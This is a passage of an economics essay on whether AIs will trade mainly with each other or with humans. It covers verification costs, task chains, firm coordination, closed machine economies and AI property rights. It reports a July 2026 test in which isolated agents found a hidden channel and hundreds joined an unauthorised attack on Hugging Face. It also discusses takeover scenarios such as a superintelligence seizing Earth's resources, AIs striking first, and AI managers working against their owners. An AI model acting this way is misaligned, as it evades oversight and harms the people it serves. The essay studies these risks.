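| Waiting | Hours or days | The AI waits for the human | Seconds |
| Paying | Routine | Routine if the human has approved a budget | Automatic for small sums |
| Enforcing the deal | Courts and reputation | Courts can reach the human or the AI's owner | Weak if nobody stands behind the agents |

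AIs may be worse than humans at keeping promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that anyone can start or end an AI agent at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that supports long-term cooperation, and its promises may not be credible. The paper proposes letting agents negotiate contracts that bind them. Gondauri and Batiashvili list other costs of dealing with machines, including model errors, failures in the software that connects agents, gaps in the records that auditors need, and the work humans do to override the machines.

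The size of the deal also matters. Involving a person for ten minutes at $30 an hour adds $5 to the cost, which is 0.05% of a $10,000 contract but 100 times the price of a five-cent piece of data. Humans are therefore likely to lose their role in small, frequent trades long before they lose it in large ones.

Waiting becomes more expensive as the AI economy grows faster. Suppose $1 million of equipment stands idle for a day while someone decides whether to approve a purchase. If the money could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the delay costs about $270. If it could double in a year, the delay costs about $1,900. Humans would therefore become more expensive to deal with even if they worked as fast as before.

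### Why the better worker can lose the job

A human can be better than AI at one step in a process and still lose that work because AI does the steps before and after it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. Either a person does a step, or AI does it and a person checks the result. If AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, the person checks only the last one. The cost of checking is therefore the same however many steps the chain has.

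Longer chains fail more often, because AI has to get every step right, and the person has to try again after each failure. The expected human time is

time to instruct the AI and check the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right.

Suppose a company needs someone to gather data, choose a method and draft a report. The numbers come from an example by Demirer and colleagues and are in minutes.

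| Step | Human does it | Human checks one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Choose a method | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the company considers each step separately, the human should do the first two and AI should draft the report, which takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If AI does all three steps, it succeeds in only about 26% of attempts, so the human checks 3.9 reports on average. At 4 minutes per check, that takes 15.6 minutes. AI should therefore choose the method, even though it fails at this 70% of the time and the human does it faster.

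The chain saves time mainly because nobody has to gather or check the data separately. If the human chose the method, the chain would break at that point. The saving also depends on the final check revealing mistakes from earlier steps. If finding those mistakes took 10 minutes rather than 4, the chain would take 39 minutes and would no longer be faster than the original plan.

The cost of passing work between people or machines weakens the argument from comparative advantage, which compares only the cost of doing each step. An AI that buys one step from a human in the middle of a long process has to explain the work, wait for it and check it before another AI can continue. The human might have to be much better at that step to be worth the trouble.

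The time AI saves also depends on whether the steps that suit it are next to each other. Suppose two steps each take a person 8 minutes, AI succeeds at each 70% of the time, and a person spends 6 minutes checking each attempt until one succeeds. If the steps are far apart, each needs its own check, and using AI takes an average of 8.6 minutes of human time per step, so the person does both by hand. If they are adjacent, AI can do both before a single 6-minute check, which takes an average of 12.2 minutes of human time instead of 16. Better AI may change little for a while and then take over several neighbouring steps at once, when giving it a longer chain starts to save human time.

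Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two sets of workflows. One was a US database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations, which they combined with records of what people use the chatbot Claude for. The database doesn't list the tasks in sequence, so they had a language model order them. The other set had 13,482 steps from business processes, in the order practitioners had recorded.

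AI did an average of 1.45 steps in a row in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both figures are higher than a random arrangement would give. Among tasks in similar occupations or types of activity, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if AI also did the task next to it. Whether AI did the task two steps away made no clear difference. AI did less of the work in business processes where the steps that suited it were scattered, but there was no clear effect of this kind in the occupations.

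These results are associations, so they don't prove that chaining caused the pattern. The chains were also short, with people doing or checking the work after every one or two AI steps. The usage records come from research published in 2025, and chains may have lengthened since.

### Human checking as the scarce input

As AI takes on longer tasks, checking its work becomes a larger share of what people still do. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking will become the main limit on growth. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. They think chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code spread early because people could check the results in seconds.

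Their comparison of the two costs gives four kinds of work:

| | Humans can afford to check it | Humans can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people verify it | AI may do the work without proper checks |
| Hard to automate | Skilled humans do the work | Humans rely on judgement that is hard to explain or test |

If every AI product needed a human check, AIs would depend heavily on humans. Suppose AIs draft 10,000 contracts a day and a lawyer can check 40. Checking them all takes 250 lawyers, or 2,500 if AIs draft ten times as many. But a firm that checks only one contract in 100 needs two or three lawyers for the original 10,000. Demand for human checking depends on whether customers, insurers or governments insist on it.

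Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip checks, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear some of the harm. They also warn against relying on AI to check AI. Suppose an AI that drafts contracts makes a serious mistake in 5% of them. A checker that misses 10% of those mistakes would leave 0.5% of all contracts with a serious mistake. A checker with similar training might share many of the first AI's blind spots and miss 60%, which would leave 3%.

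The supply of human checkers could also shrink. People often learn to recognise mistakes by doing junior work, which AI may take over, and experts who record their judgements help train their own replacements. But Catalini also thinks AI could help people gain expertise much faster than before, according to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026).

Even a shortage of human checkers wouldn't necessarily keep AIs in the shared economy. Human checks are most valuable for judging whether work meets human needs. If AIs were producing things for their own use, they might accept checks by other AIs. The need for human checks is therefore a strong reason for AIs to deal with humans mainly while humans are the final customers or can enforce rules.

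### How coordination limits the size of a firm

The economist Ronald Coase explained firms as a way to avoid some of the costs of using markets, such as finding prices, negotiating and enforcing contracts. Working inside one firm has costs too, and as in Becker and Murphy's model of teams, these limit how large it can usefully become. Imas and colleagues, who devised the earlier example of coders, writers and coordinators, distinguish how skilled workers are from how well they coordinate. In their example, output per worker in a firm with m workers is

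L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(y−1)

where L is the team's skill, y is its average coordination and φ measures the gain from dividing up the work. That gain rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. If y is below 1, the last term falls as the firm grows, because each worker has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per worker is highest when

best size = φ/(1−y) − 1

Imas and colleagues set φ to 1.75. The table uses a skill level of 5, the level of a balanced team of human coders and writers in their example.

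| Coordination (y) | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |

Doubling the workers' skill would double output but wouldn't change the firm's best size, whereas better coordination would raise both. If y is above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, and a single AI firm can end up supplying a large market.

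Imas and colleagues think AIs could coordinate better than people because copies of one model can share complete working files and pursue the same goal. People have limited attention, lose information when they explain things, and have their own careers to think about.

In one simulation, the AIs have a skill level of 4, and their coordination gradually rises from 0.80. Running an AI copy costs as much as the lowest wage humans will accept. All 12 human specialists keep working until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, when all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms and the number of specialists at work drops to zero.

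Under the formula, a human team of six produces 13.8 per person. The best AI firm produces 12.2 per copy when its coordination is 0.80, 13.7 at 0.85 and 15.6 at 0.90. The AIs are less skilled than a balanced human team in all three cases, but at 0.90 they produce more per copy because they work together better.

When Imas and colleagues instead hold AI coordination at 0.96 and raise the AIs' skill from 3 to 3.4, human specialist work in a mixed firm falls gradually, from the equivalent of 4.58 full-time workers to none at a skill of about 3.3. The sudden drop in the other simulation also depends on the human specialists being equally productive and willing to work for the same minimum wage. Real workers differ more, so they would probably lose their jobs more gradually.

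### When AI-AI trade disappears inside a firm

If AIs coordinate well enough to work in one giant firm, much of the trade between them will no longer be recorded as trade. In the earlier example of random trade, when AIs make 90% of output, trade between AIs makes up $81 of every $100, trade between humans and AIs $18, and trade between humans $1. If all the AIs join one firm, only $19 of recorded trade is left, and 95% of it is between humans and AIs. Gray's second reason would then seem to hold, although the AIs would need humans no more than before. A fair comparison has to include the value of what AIs supply to each other inside firms.

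The merger could also weaken humans' position, because a single buyer can hold down the price of human work, as in the example of reports and repairs.

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* questions whether advanced AIs would remain separate enough to trade at all. People trade partly because they can't copy each other's skills. A lawyer who needs an operation, for example, can't copy a surgeon's training. AIs might be able to share skills by copying weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The post argues that a unified AI would then have no more use for prices and contracts than the two halves of a brain do. It adds that the leading models are already the best at nearly every task AI can do well, so they specialise little.

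Readers of the post objected that AIs still need information about each job. A model can consider only a limited amount of information at once, so copies that work for different companies may diverge in practice. Combining what they have learned takes effort and could introduce errors or unwanted aims. Another reader expected AIs to cheat each other, which would make them cautious about sharing. The author replied that most jobs require fairly little job-specific knowledge, since people usually become competent in a new job within six months to three years.

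Having the same skills removes only one reason to trade. Two copies of the same assistant still have to bargain if they represent people who want the same holiday accommodation, and they can't both use the same chip at once. Copies have little reason to trade if they pursue the same goals and pool their property, but having the same weights doesn't guarantee that they do either.

Cheaper dealing could also make firms smaller. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if AI makes it easier to find suppliers and enforce contracts, firms may buy more from outside and do less themselves. They could still keep work in-house if it depends on records or systems that are hard to move. AI-AI trade could disappear inside large firms or grow among small ones, depending on whether the cost of coordinating within firms falls more than the cost of dealing between them.

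### How well AIs work together now

There is considerable evidence that current AIs work poorly together. Imas and colleagues report that Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams of language-model agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks. The agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work, or failed to check the work properly. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that adding agents reduced performance by 39% to 70% on tasks that required sequential planning. Without coordination, groups of agents made early errors up to 17.2 times worse.

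The failure rates alone don't show whether a single agent would have done better, so the effect of adding agents is stronger evidence of a coordination problem. Both studies are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, but more recent evidence in Imas and colleagues also suggests a coordination problem. Ord (2026) found that adding agents improved results about half as much as letting a single agent reason for longer. In a September 2026 interview, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. When developers train agents together, the agents easily settle into working separately instead of dividing the work.

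During an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange about 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown in coordination, because the agents acted on false beliefs about how the test would grade them instead of doing their tasks. But hundreds of agents still organised a joint attack without a channel designed for that purpose, so tests of assigned teamwork may underestimate what agents can do together.

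Poor coordination among AIs can make human coordinators useful. In a scenario where AIs are more skilled than any human but coordinate no better than people, Imas and colleagues find that people who coordinate AIs earn 0.48, compared with 0.39 for coders and writers, who compete with AIs. Both groups earn far less than they did before AI.

### Whether AIs prefer offers from AIs

AI buyers could favour AI sellers even when a human offers the same thing. Laurito, Davis and colleagues, in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), asked language models to recommend one of two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently preferred the model-written description, though only slightly when GPT-3.5 had written it. The models tested are now old, so the size of the preference may have changed.

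If models prefer their own writing to other machine writing, that could encourage copies of one system to deal mainly with each other. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models recognise and favour their own text when they act as judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the product experiment, found that models shared a preference for machine writing but had no detectable extra preference for their own.

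Both descriptions were of the same product, so the experiment shows a preference about wording. A human seller could overcome it by asking a model to write the offer, which costs very little. A preference for products made by AIs or for AIs as suppliers would be harder to overcome, but the experiment doesn't test for that.

Differences in bargaining ability may do more lasting harm. Tomašev and colleagues cite an early study by Zhu and colleagues (2025) in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. A person with a weak assistant, or none, could still trade but might get less of the benefit. Paying 1% more on $20,000 of purchases a year would cost her $200. AIs can negotiate far more often than people, so small disadvantages could add up.

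### Giving humans AI representatives

The technology that makes trade between AIs cheap can also make it cheaper to deal with humans. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents can reduce the cost of searching, communicating and making contracts on people's behalf. They could also make it easier to find out what people want, confirm who they are and enforce agreements. In slides about the same work, Horton and colleagues point out that many costs of trading are labour costs, which advanced AI could greatly reduce.

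Suppose a service costs $20 before transaction costs. Dealing with a human supplier adds $10, while dealing with an AI supplier adds $1. AI representatives then reduce these added costs to $1 for the human supplier and $0.01 for the AI supplier.

| | Total cost from a human | Total cost from an AI | Extra cost of choosing the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI representatives | $30.00 | $21.00 | 43% |
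| With AI representatives | $21.00 | $20.01 | 5% |

The ratio of friction with a human to friction with an AI is misleading, because buyers care about total cost. The ratio can rise from 10 to 100 while the human becomes much more competitive, if the extra cost of dealing with the human falls from 43% to 5%. With a trade elasticity of 5, that fall means AIs can produce about 61% of output, up from about 25%, before AI-AI links outweigh human-AI links.

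Representatives probably help humans more as buyers than as workers. An assistant can find a plumber, agree a price and arrange payment in seconds, but the plumber still needs an hour to fit the pipe. Arranging the job faster doesn't make the work itself fast enough for an AI customer that needs it done immediately.

The agents also create new friction, including the congestion and hidden prices that Shahidi and colleagues mention. If sending an enquiry is free, for example, a human tradesperson who used to receive ten a week might receive thousands, mostly from agents that are only comparing prices. Sellers could also make their prices more complicated so that agents can't easily compare them.

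When a person lets her AI assistant decide what to buy, a human-AI trading link becomes an AI-AI link. A rise in AI-AI trade could therefore mean that friction has fallen for humans too.

### Why some separation might be worth the cost

Making it as easy as possible for humans and AIs to trade would also make it easier for a crisis to spread between them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe permeability, the extent to which AI markets and the human economy affect each other, as something people should design. They treat it as a separate question from whether anyone planned the market. A company could deliberately build a sealed market to test its agents, or one open to outside customers. Either kind could also develop without a plan.

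They argue for some separation mainly because of speed. In the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers have linked to automated trading, programs reacted to each other faster than people could respond. Those programs were much simpler than current AI agents and traded mainly in financial markets. Agents that bought electricity, transport and food could spread a similar failure much more widely, and safeguards would have to be in place before it began.

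Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency and controlling how they exchange it for ordinary money. They also expect the rules to differ between industries, and say agents in high-risk ones might have to prove themselves in a sealed market before trading outside it.

Any barrier makes ordinary trade slower or more expensive, so it may cost more than it saves. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a crash among AI agents will cost humans 10% of their annual income. The average loss is 0.5% of income a year, so a barrier that halved the damage would save 0.25%. If humans spend 40% of their income on AI products and the barrier makes those products 1% more expensive, it costs them about 0.4% of their income. People might still want the barrier as insurance against a rare disaster. As with tariffs, it would cost them less if the extra 1% were a charge rather than a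 delay.

A barrier that operated only in an emergency could add even less to the cost of trade. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and similar halts in agent markets would not affect human-AI trade on most days. A permanent delay on trade between humans and AIs would make every human a slower partner, giving AIs a reason to buy from each other instead.

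## Testing whether the AI side could and would do without humans

Even if AIs can trade cheaply with each other, they can leave the shared economy only if they can supply everything they need, which they can't do as of October 2026. But machines already do some of the work in most of the industries AIs depend on, so it matters which parts of that work still need people and how long AIs could manage without those people.

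### What AI production still needs from people

The table gives a rough picture. The last column is a guess at what would happen if people stopped working and nothing replaced them.

| AIs need | What machines do | What people do | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Software balances supply and demand | Build and repair power stations and lines | Failures begin within days or weeks |
| Repair | Software finds faults and moves work to other computers | Replace broken parts and cooling equipment | Capacity shrinks over months |
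| Chips | Robots carry silicon wafers between machines | Build chip factories and maintain their equipment | No new chips, but old ones last for years |
| Minerals | Driverless trucks work in some mines | Find deposits, maintain equipment, run refineries | Stocks last for months or years |
| Legal standing | Agents hold digital money and pay for services | Own property, sign contracts, answer in court | Large deals become insecure |

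To do without humans, AIs would have to fill every row of the table at once. If 5% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years, but only if something kept the power on.

A small human contribution can also hold back a large machine economy. Suppose a $10,000 robot contains one $100 bearing that only human machinists can make. If they make a million bearings a year, nobody can build more than a million robots a year. The bearing is only 1% of the robot's cost, but robot makers have a strong reason to automate it because it limits their growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that the supply of workers has always been the critical limit on physical production, because nobody can manufacture a worker. Capable robots would remove that limit.

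Legal standing may be easier to replace than physical work. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that even an agent operating through a shell company depends on a human director or beneficiary, and proposes that agents use blockchains instead. An agent would earn digital money, rent computing power and buy electricity, while a program held each payment until it had proof of delivery.

A program that can release payments would replace the human banker, but AIs would still depend on humans for electricity. The program couldn't stop someone from unplugging the computer it runs on.

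### An economy of machines, for machines

If AIs did acquire all these abilities, they wouldn't need human customers to keep their economy going. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, treats humans and machines as the same kind of economic actor. Both supply work, and both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Economists usually call the food humans eat consumption and the electricity machines use investment, but both keep a worker going.

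By this reckoning, machines already accounted for a lot of spending in 2018. Korinek counts $3.6 trillion of American investment as spending on machines, compared with $13.9 trillion of human consumption. People or their companies made those purchases, so the figures measure where resources went, not who controlled them.

An earlier version, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), gives the equations. In the simplest case,

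output = T^α × (a × H + b × M)^(1−α)

where T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land, H and M are the numbers of humans and machines, a and b are their productivities, and α measures how much output depends on the fixed resource. Each population grows until its share of output only just maintains it.

Suppose T is 1, α is one half, a machine does four times as much work as a human, and each needs 0.1 units of output a year. The equation then gives three possible long-run outcomes.

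| | Humans | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Humans own the land and the machines | 133 | 67 | 20 |
| Machines own the land | 0 | 400 | 40 |

Output is highest when there are no humans. Machines produce 40 units and use all 40 to maintain themselves, so there is no shortage of demand. Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to buy its goods. Adding one human worker to this machine-only economy would raise output by only 0.0125 units, an eighth of what she needs to live.

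Ownership makes most of the difference. When humans own everything, they keep adding machines until one more would only cover its own upkeep, and the economy supports a third more people than it could without machines. Korinek finds that, if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- AIs have no property rights, so humans keep all the income beyond what machines need for upkeep.
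- AIs have no use for the scarce resources that go into human necessities.
- Only human labour can make something that AIs can't do without.

The model greatly simplifies how populations behave by assuming that people multiply until they are close to starvation, which doesn't happen in rich countries. It also assumes that machines can build and repair each other, so it proves that a machine economy is consistent with economic theory, not that anyone knows how to build one. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), AIs can gain resources by being more productive or more patient within the market, or by using force outside it. Korinek's example of force is a computer virus, which uses other people's machines without paying.

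### How a closed loop could form

Scott Alexander describes a gradual route to a machine economy in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent algorithm, each time to increase profit. Later, an automated investment fund owns the company, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Every step makes business sense, but by the end people no longer use the batteries.

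He also gives a minimal example of a closed loop, in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can keep growing without outside customers.

Alexander doubts that many such loops would arise. The earliest companies had to sell to humans, later companies sold to those companies, and humans supplied the original investment. Unless someone made a mistake, the whole chain should serve human wants, however long it became. He thinks small errors that compound are the more likely danger. If each company in a chain of 100 passed on 99% of what its customer wanted, about 37% would remain at the end.

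He imagines a philanthropist creating an automated charity that buys only mathematical research, and reasons that it would matter little if it held 0.1% of the money. That is true at first, but if the charity reinvested everything and its wealth doubled every year relative to everyone else's, it would hold about half of the money after ten years. Korinek's point about patience applies, because an AI that doesn't spend on comfort or retirement can save more than a human.

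Hadfield and Koh describe a model of self-copying "mutant" machines, which shows another way a loop could form without anyone wanting it. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that the result might change if each additional copy cost more to make. Rising costs might limit how much of the economy the mutants took over, but they wouldn't make the mutants useful to people.

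Andrew Critch's "production web", from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, combines many such companies. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing trade with each other until together they need nothing from outside the web. No single AI plans this. Firms that keep humans in charge are slower and lose business, so competition pushes every firm to replace them. The web eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and clean water.

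It isn't obvious why shareholders would let this happen. A fully automated firm whose managers served its owners could trade in the same network just as efficiently, and its owners wouldn't want it to ruin their drinking water. So the scenario requires more than automation, such as AI managers that don't quite do what owners want, or harm that each firm can impose on everyone else. Governments already limit that kind of harm with pollution laws, but they would need to understand what the firms were doing in time to act.

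In experiments, current AI agents form economic relations among themselves, but only under some conditions. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six agents at a time in small simulated worlds where staying active used energy. Agents could talk, vote and give each other energy, but nobody told them to trade. In a world without productive work, they sent 83 messages and made no transfers. In 12 worlds where solving cybersecurity puzzles earned energy, they made 86 transfers, some of them loans, but none in two of those worlds.

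All the new energy came from puzzles that the researchers chose and paid for. The 12 worlds produced 944 units, about a quarter of the agents' running costs at the prices the researchers set. The agents traded with each other while relying on their starting balances and one outside customer, so the experiment is evidence that AIs can trade, but not that they can support themselves.

### When automation can pay for its own growth

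Even an economy that could automate everything would have to pay for the machines. Workers supply some of that money through savings accounts and pension funds, but automation may cut the wages they save from. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without workers' savings, a point they call automation breakaway.

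Their model has ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, human labour, and artificial labour. Artificial labour does work that a person would otherwise do, but an owner can buy more of it, as with a machine. Breakaway occurs when

s₁ × income from capital + s₂ × income from artificial labour ≥ investment needed

where s₁ and s₂ are the fractions of each income that its owners save. The investment has to replace whatever wears out and also automate further tasks.

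Suppose total output is $100, owners save half of their income and workers save a tenth.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Income from capital | $35 | $35 |
| Income from artificial labour | $13 | $39 |
| Wages | $52 | $26 |
| Owners' saving | $24 | $37 |
| Workers' saving | $5.20 | $2.60 |
| Investment needed | $28 | $34 |
| Owners' saving minus investment needed | −$4 | +$3 |

Early on, automation can continue only because workers' savings fill the $4 gap. Later, owners can pay for everything themselves. Output hasn't grown, but income has moved from workers, who save little, to owners, who save a lot. Even if output had fallen to $95, with the same division of income and the same investment, owners would have had about $1 to spare. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that further automation can bring breakaway closer even while it makes the economy less productive.

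Breakaway is a financial condition, not a technological one. In the later column, people still earn $26 for work that machines may be unable to do, and if people stopped working, production could stop too. Conversely, if machines did nearly all the work but their owners spent 80% of their income on yachts, saving could be too low to keep automation going.

A few tasks that still need humans can keep many people at work. In the model, a job stays with a human if any of its core tasks needs one. If AI can do a random 90% of all tasks, a job with five core tasks has a 41% chance of still needing a person.

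Breakaway might not last either. In the simplest version of the model, automating the next 1% of all tasks costs five times as much when 90% are already automated as when 50% are. Automation will need outside money again unless the extra saving from each advance covers the higher cost of the next.

Breakaway does not necessarily make workers poorer either. If human and artificial labour are hard to substitute for each other, adding more artificial labour raises total wages. With the 35% capital share in the example, wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labour is above about 2.9.

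Who the owners are matters most for the question of separation, and they can all be human. After breakaway, automation no longer depends on workers' savings, but shareholders can still decide where the money goes and spend the profits on themselves. AIs would be financially independent of humans only if they also controlled the income from capital and artificial labour. Edhan and Hellman's condition is therefore at most an early warning of separation, and workers would lose influence over investment well before humanity as a whole did.

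### Why a group would leave a competitive market

Even if AIs could support themselves without humans, they might prefer not to. Xu says that machines have no drive of their own to survive or prosper, so people have to give them goals. Korinek cites the opposing view that a sufficiently intelligent agent would seek resources and self-preservation because both help achieve almost any final goal. Economists can set this dispute aside by asking whether a group of AIs would get more of whatever it wants by leaving the shared economy.

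In a competitive equilibrium, everyone takes prices as given and buys the best combination of goods they can afford, and supply equals demand. A standard theorem says that no group can then do better by leaving with what it owns. The proof is short:

1. Suppose a group could leave and make at least one member better off, with no member worse off.
2. At market prices, the better-off member's new goods must cost more than her income. Otherwise she would have bought them already.
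3. The other members' new goods must cost at least as much as their incomes. If something equally good were cheaper, they could have bought it and spent the change on something more.
4. The group's new goods are therefore worth more, at market prices, than its total income.
5. But the group already earns as much as its resources can produce at those prices, so it couldn't make these goods alone.

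In the earlier example of reports and repairs, the competitive price is 3 reports per repair, and an AI day is worth 60 reports. Any mix of goods the AIs could make alone in that time is also worth exactly 60 reports, so they could do as well by leaving, but no better.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- No trader or bloc is large enough to influence prices.
- Traders affect each other only through trade, and everyone wants more of something.
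- The group can use the same production methods inside and outside the market, and the cost per unit doesn't depend on scale.
- Being in the market doesn't bring taxes or rules that leaving would avoid.
- The group leaves with only what it owns.

Some failures of these assumptions give humans and AIs more reason to stay in one economy. If unit costs fall as production grows, a shared market becomes more attractive. If AIs form a bloc, they can stay and use their buying power to bargain for a better price.

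Separation therefore needs one of three causes. The first is friction in trade between humans and AIs. Traders already avoid any deal whose friction exceeds its benefit, so if this becomes true of every deal between the two groups, the market will separate without anyone having to leave it. The second is burdensome shared rules, because a group that escapes a tax or a mandatory delay may gain more than it loses in trade. The third is the taking of property. An AI economy that stopped paying dividends to human shareholders would gain by keeping what belonged to them, and the theorem doesn't cover such gains.

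This refines the original claim that a larger economy benefits everyone. Competitive trade by itself gives no group a reason to leave the shared economy, but a group much larger than the other may lose very little by leaving, as the calculation of each side's loss from autarky showed.

### A model in which the strong ignore the weak

The model in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all of this, because in it two sides can refuse to trade even when each makes something the other values more. A fixed amount of money circulates among agents, and each agent divides its spending between its own products and other agents' in proportions that never change. An agent's long-run satisfaction depends on how much money it ends up holding and how much satisfaction each dollar buys.

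Suppose two agents, A and B, have $1 between them. A gets 1 unit of satisfaction from each dollar it spends on itself and 1.5 from each dollar it spends on B, and B spends everything on A. If A also spends everything on B, each holds half the money on average, and A gets 0.75 units per round. If A buys only from itself, all the money flows to A and stays there, so A gets 1 unit per round. A therefore does better by not buying from B, even though B's product gives it more satisfaction per dollar.

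Buying B's product halves the money A holds, so A needs that product to be at least twice as good as its own. If B's product gave 3 units per dollar, A would get 1.5 by buying and 1 by refusing. Cai and colleagues prove that in a world of two agents, trade can occur in equilibrium only if each gets at least twice as much satisfaction per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Even then, not trading is also an equilibrium, because an agent that started buying alone would never get its money back.

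They then consider two strong agents, which might be superintelligent AIs, and two weak ones, which might be humans. Every buyer gets more satisfaction per dollar from either strong agent than from either weak one. A strong agent has no reason to buy from a weak one, because it would get more per dollar by buying from itself and would also keep the money. The weak agents then can't afford to buy from the strong ones, because they would never earn back what they spent. Each pair therefore trades only within itself, and the superintelligent agents contribute nothing to the humans.

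The result depends on Cai and colleagues' assumption that the satisfaction each dollar buys is fixed, so prices never change. Suppose a dollar buys a strong agent 10 units of satisfaction from the other strong agent but only 1 unit from a human. In an ordinary market, humans who couldn't sell would cut their prices. Once they charged less than 10 cents for what had cost a dollar, their product would be better value, and the strong agent would start buying it. David Hume argued similarly in the 18th century that when a country loses money, its prices fall until foreigners want its goods again.

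The doubling rule has the same weakness. It also assumes that A is large enough for its purchases to change how much money it holds in the long run, and that each agent offers only one kind of product. Cai and colleagues plan to add different products and a growing money supply. As it stands, their paper is poor evidence that advanced AIs would refuse to trade with humans in a market where prices can move.

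Prices can't always fall far enough, though. The human product is worth at most 10 cents to the strong agent. If explaining the order and checking the result cost 12 cents, the strong agent wouldn't take the product even for free. If they cost 4 cents, humans could sell the product for up to 6 cents, but they might not be able to live on that income. A minimum wage would have the same effect as a fixed price if it kept the price of the human product above 6 cents.

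### Taking instead of trading

The theorem about leaving assumes that each side keeps what it owns. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no reason to let humans keep what they own. He imagines one that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its energy. Leaving a gap so that Earth still got sunlight would mean giving up only about 0.000000045% of that energy. Yudkowsky argues that the superintelligence still wouldn't leave one, just as the billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't send a stranger $77, the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

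Yudkowsky also doesn't think trade would save Earth. Comparative advantage implies that humans could produce something worth buying, but not that they would produce more with $77 worth of sunlight than a superintelligence could. His example is Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with the people living there but often wanted the land more than anything its owners could sell them. He writes that the labour of the people there "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

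He is right that gains from trade don't protect property. The comparison with Arnault is less convincing, because Arnault also doesn't take $77 from strangers, since he would gain very little and might get into trouble. If attacking Earth carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything, a superintelligence's expected loss would be about twice the value of the sunlight. Because it would give up so little by sparing Earth, a very small reason to do so would be enough, such as caution, a profitable trade or slight concern for humans.

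But the superintelligence might see no risk in attacking, or might think it riskier to leave humans free to build a rival AI. Sparing Earth would also require a much larger sacrifice before AIs could expand into space, because farmland and power stations could then be a large part of everything there was to own.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a way to make trade more attractive. They start from a situation where AIs have no legal rights and have goals that humans dislike. Humans can switch an AI off or confiscate whatever it has, so it has little to lose by attacking first. Humans know this, so they also have a reason to attack first. Both sides might prefer peace, but neither can trust the other's promise to keep it.

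Salib and Goldstein argue that humans should let AIs own property, make contracts and go to court when someone breaks them. AIs could then keep what they earned, and each side would lose future trade if it attacked the other. The two sides could start with small deals and wouldn't need to share any values.

The effect of such rights depends on what each side could gain. Suppose trade with humans is worth $8 a year to the AIs, as in the earlier example, and human land and power stations would bring them $20 a year. Seizing the land and power stations would cost $100 in damage. At 10% interest, $8 a year forever is worth $80 today, and $20 a year forever is worth $200.

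| Situation | Value of trading to AIs | Value of taking to AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Humans confiscate half of what AIs gain from trade | $40 | $100 |
| Humans respect AI property | $80 | $100 |
| Someone also punishes taking, at an expected cost of $50 | $80 | $50 |

In this example, rights for AIs double the value of trade, but it is a penalty for taking human property that makes trade the better choice. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would be enough by itself if trade were worth more or an attack would hurt the AIs more, which is probably the case while AIs still rely on human repair crews and chip factories. The proposal becomes weaker as AIs become self-sufficient, because they have less to lose by ending trade and less to fear from human courts.

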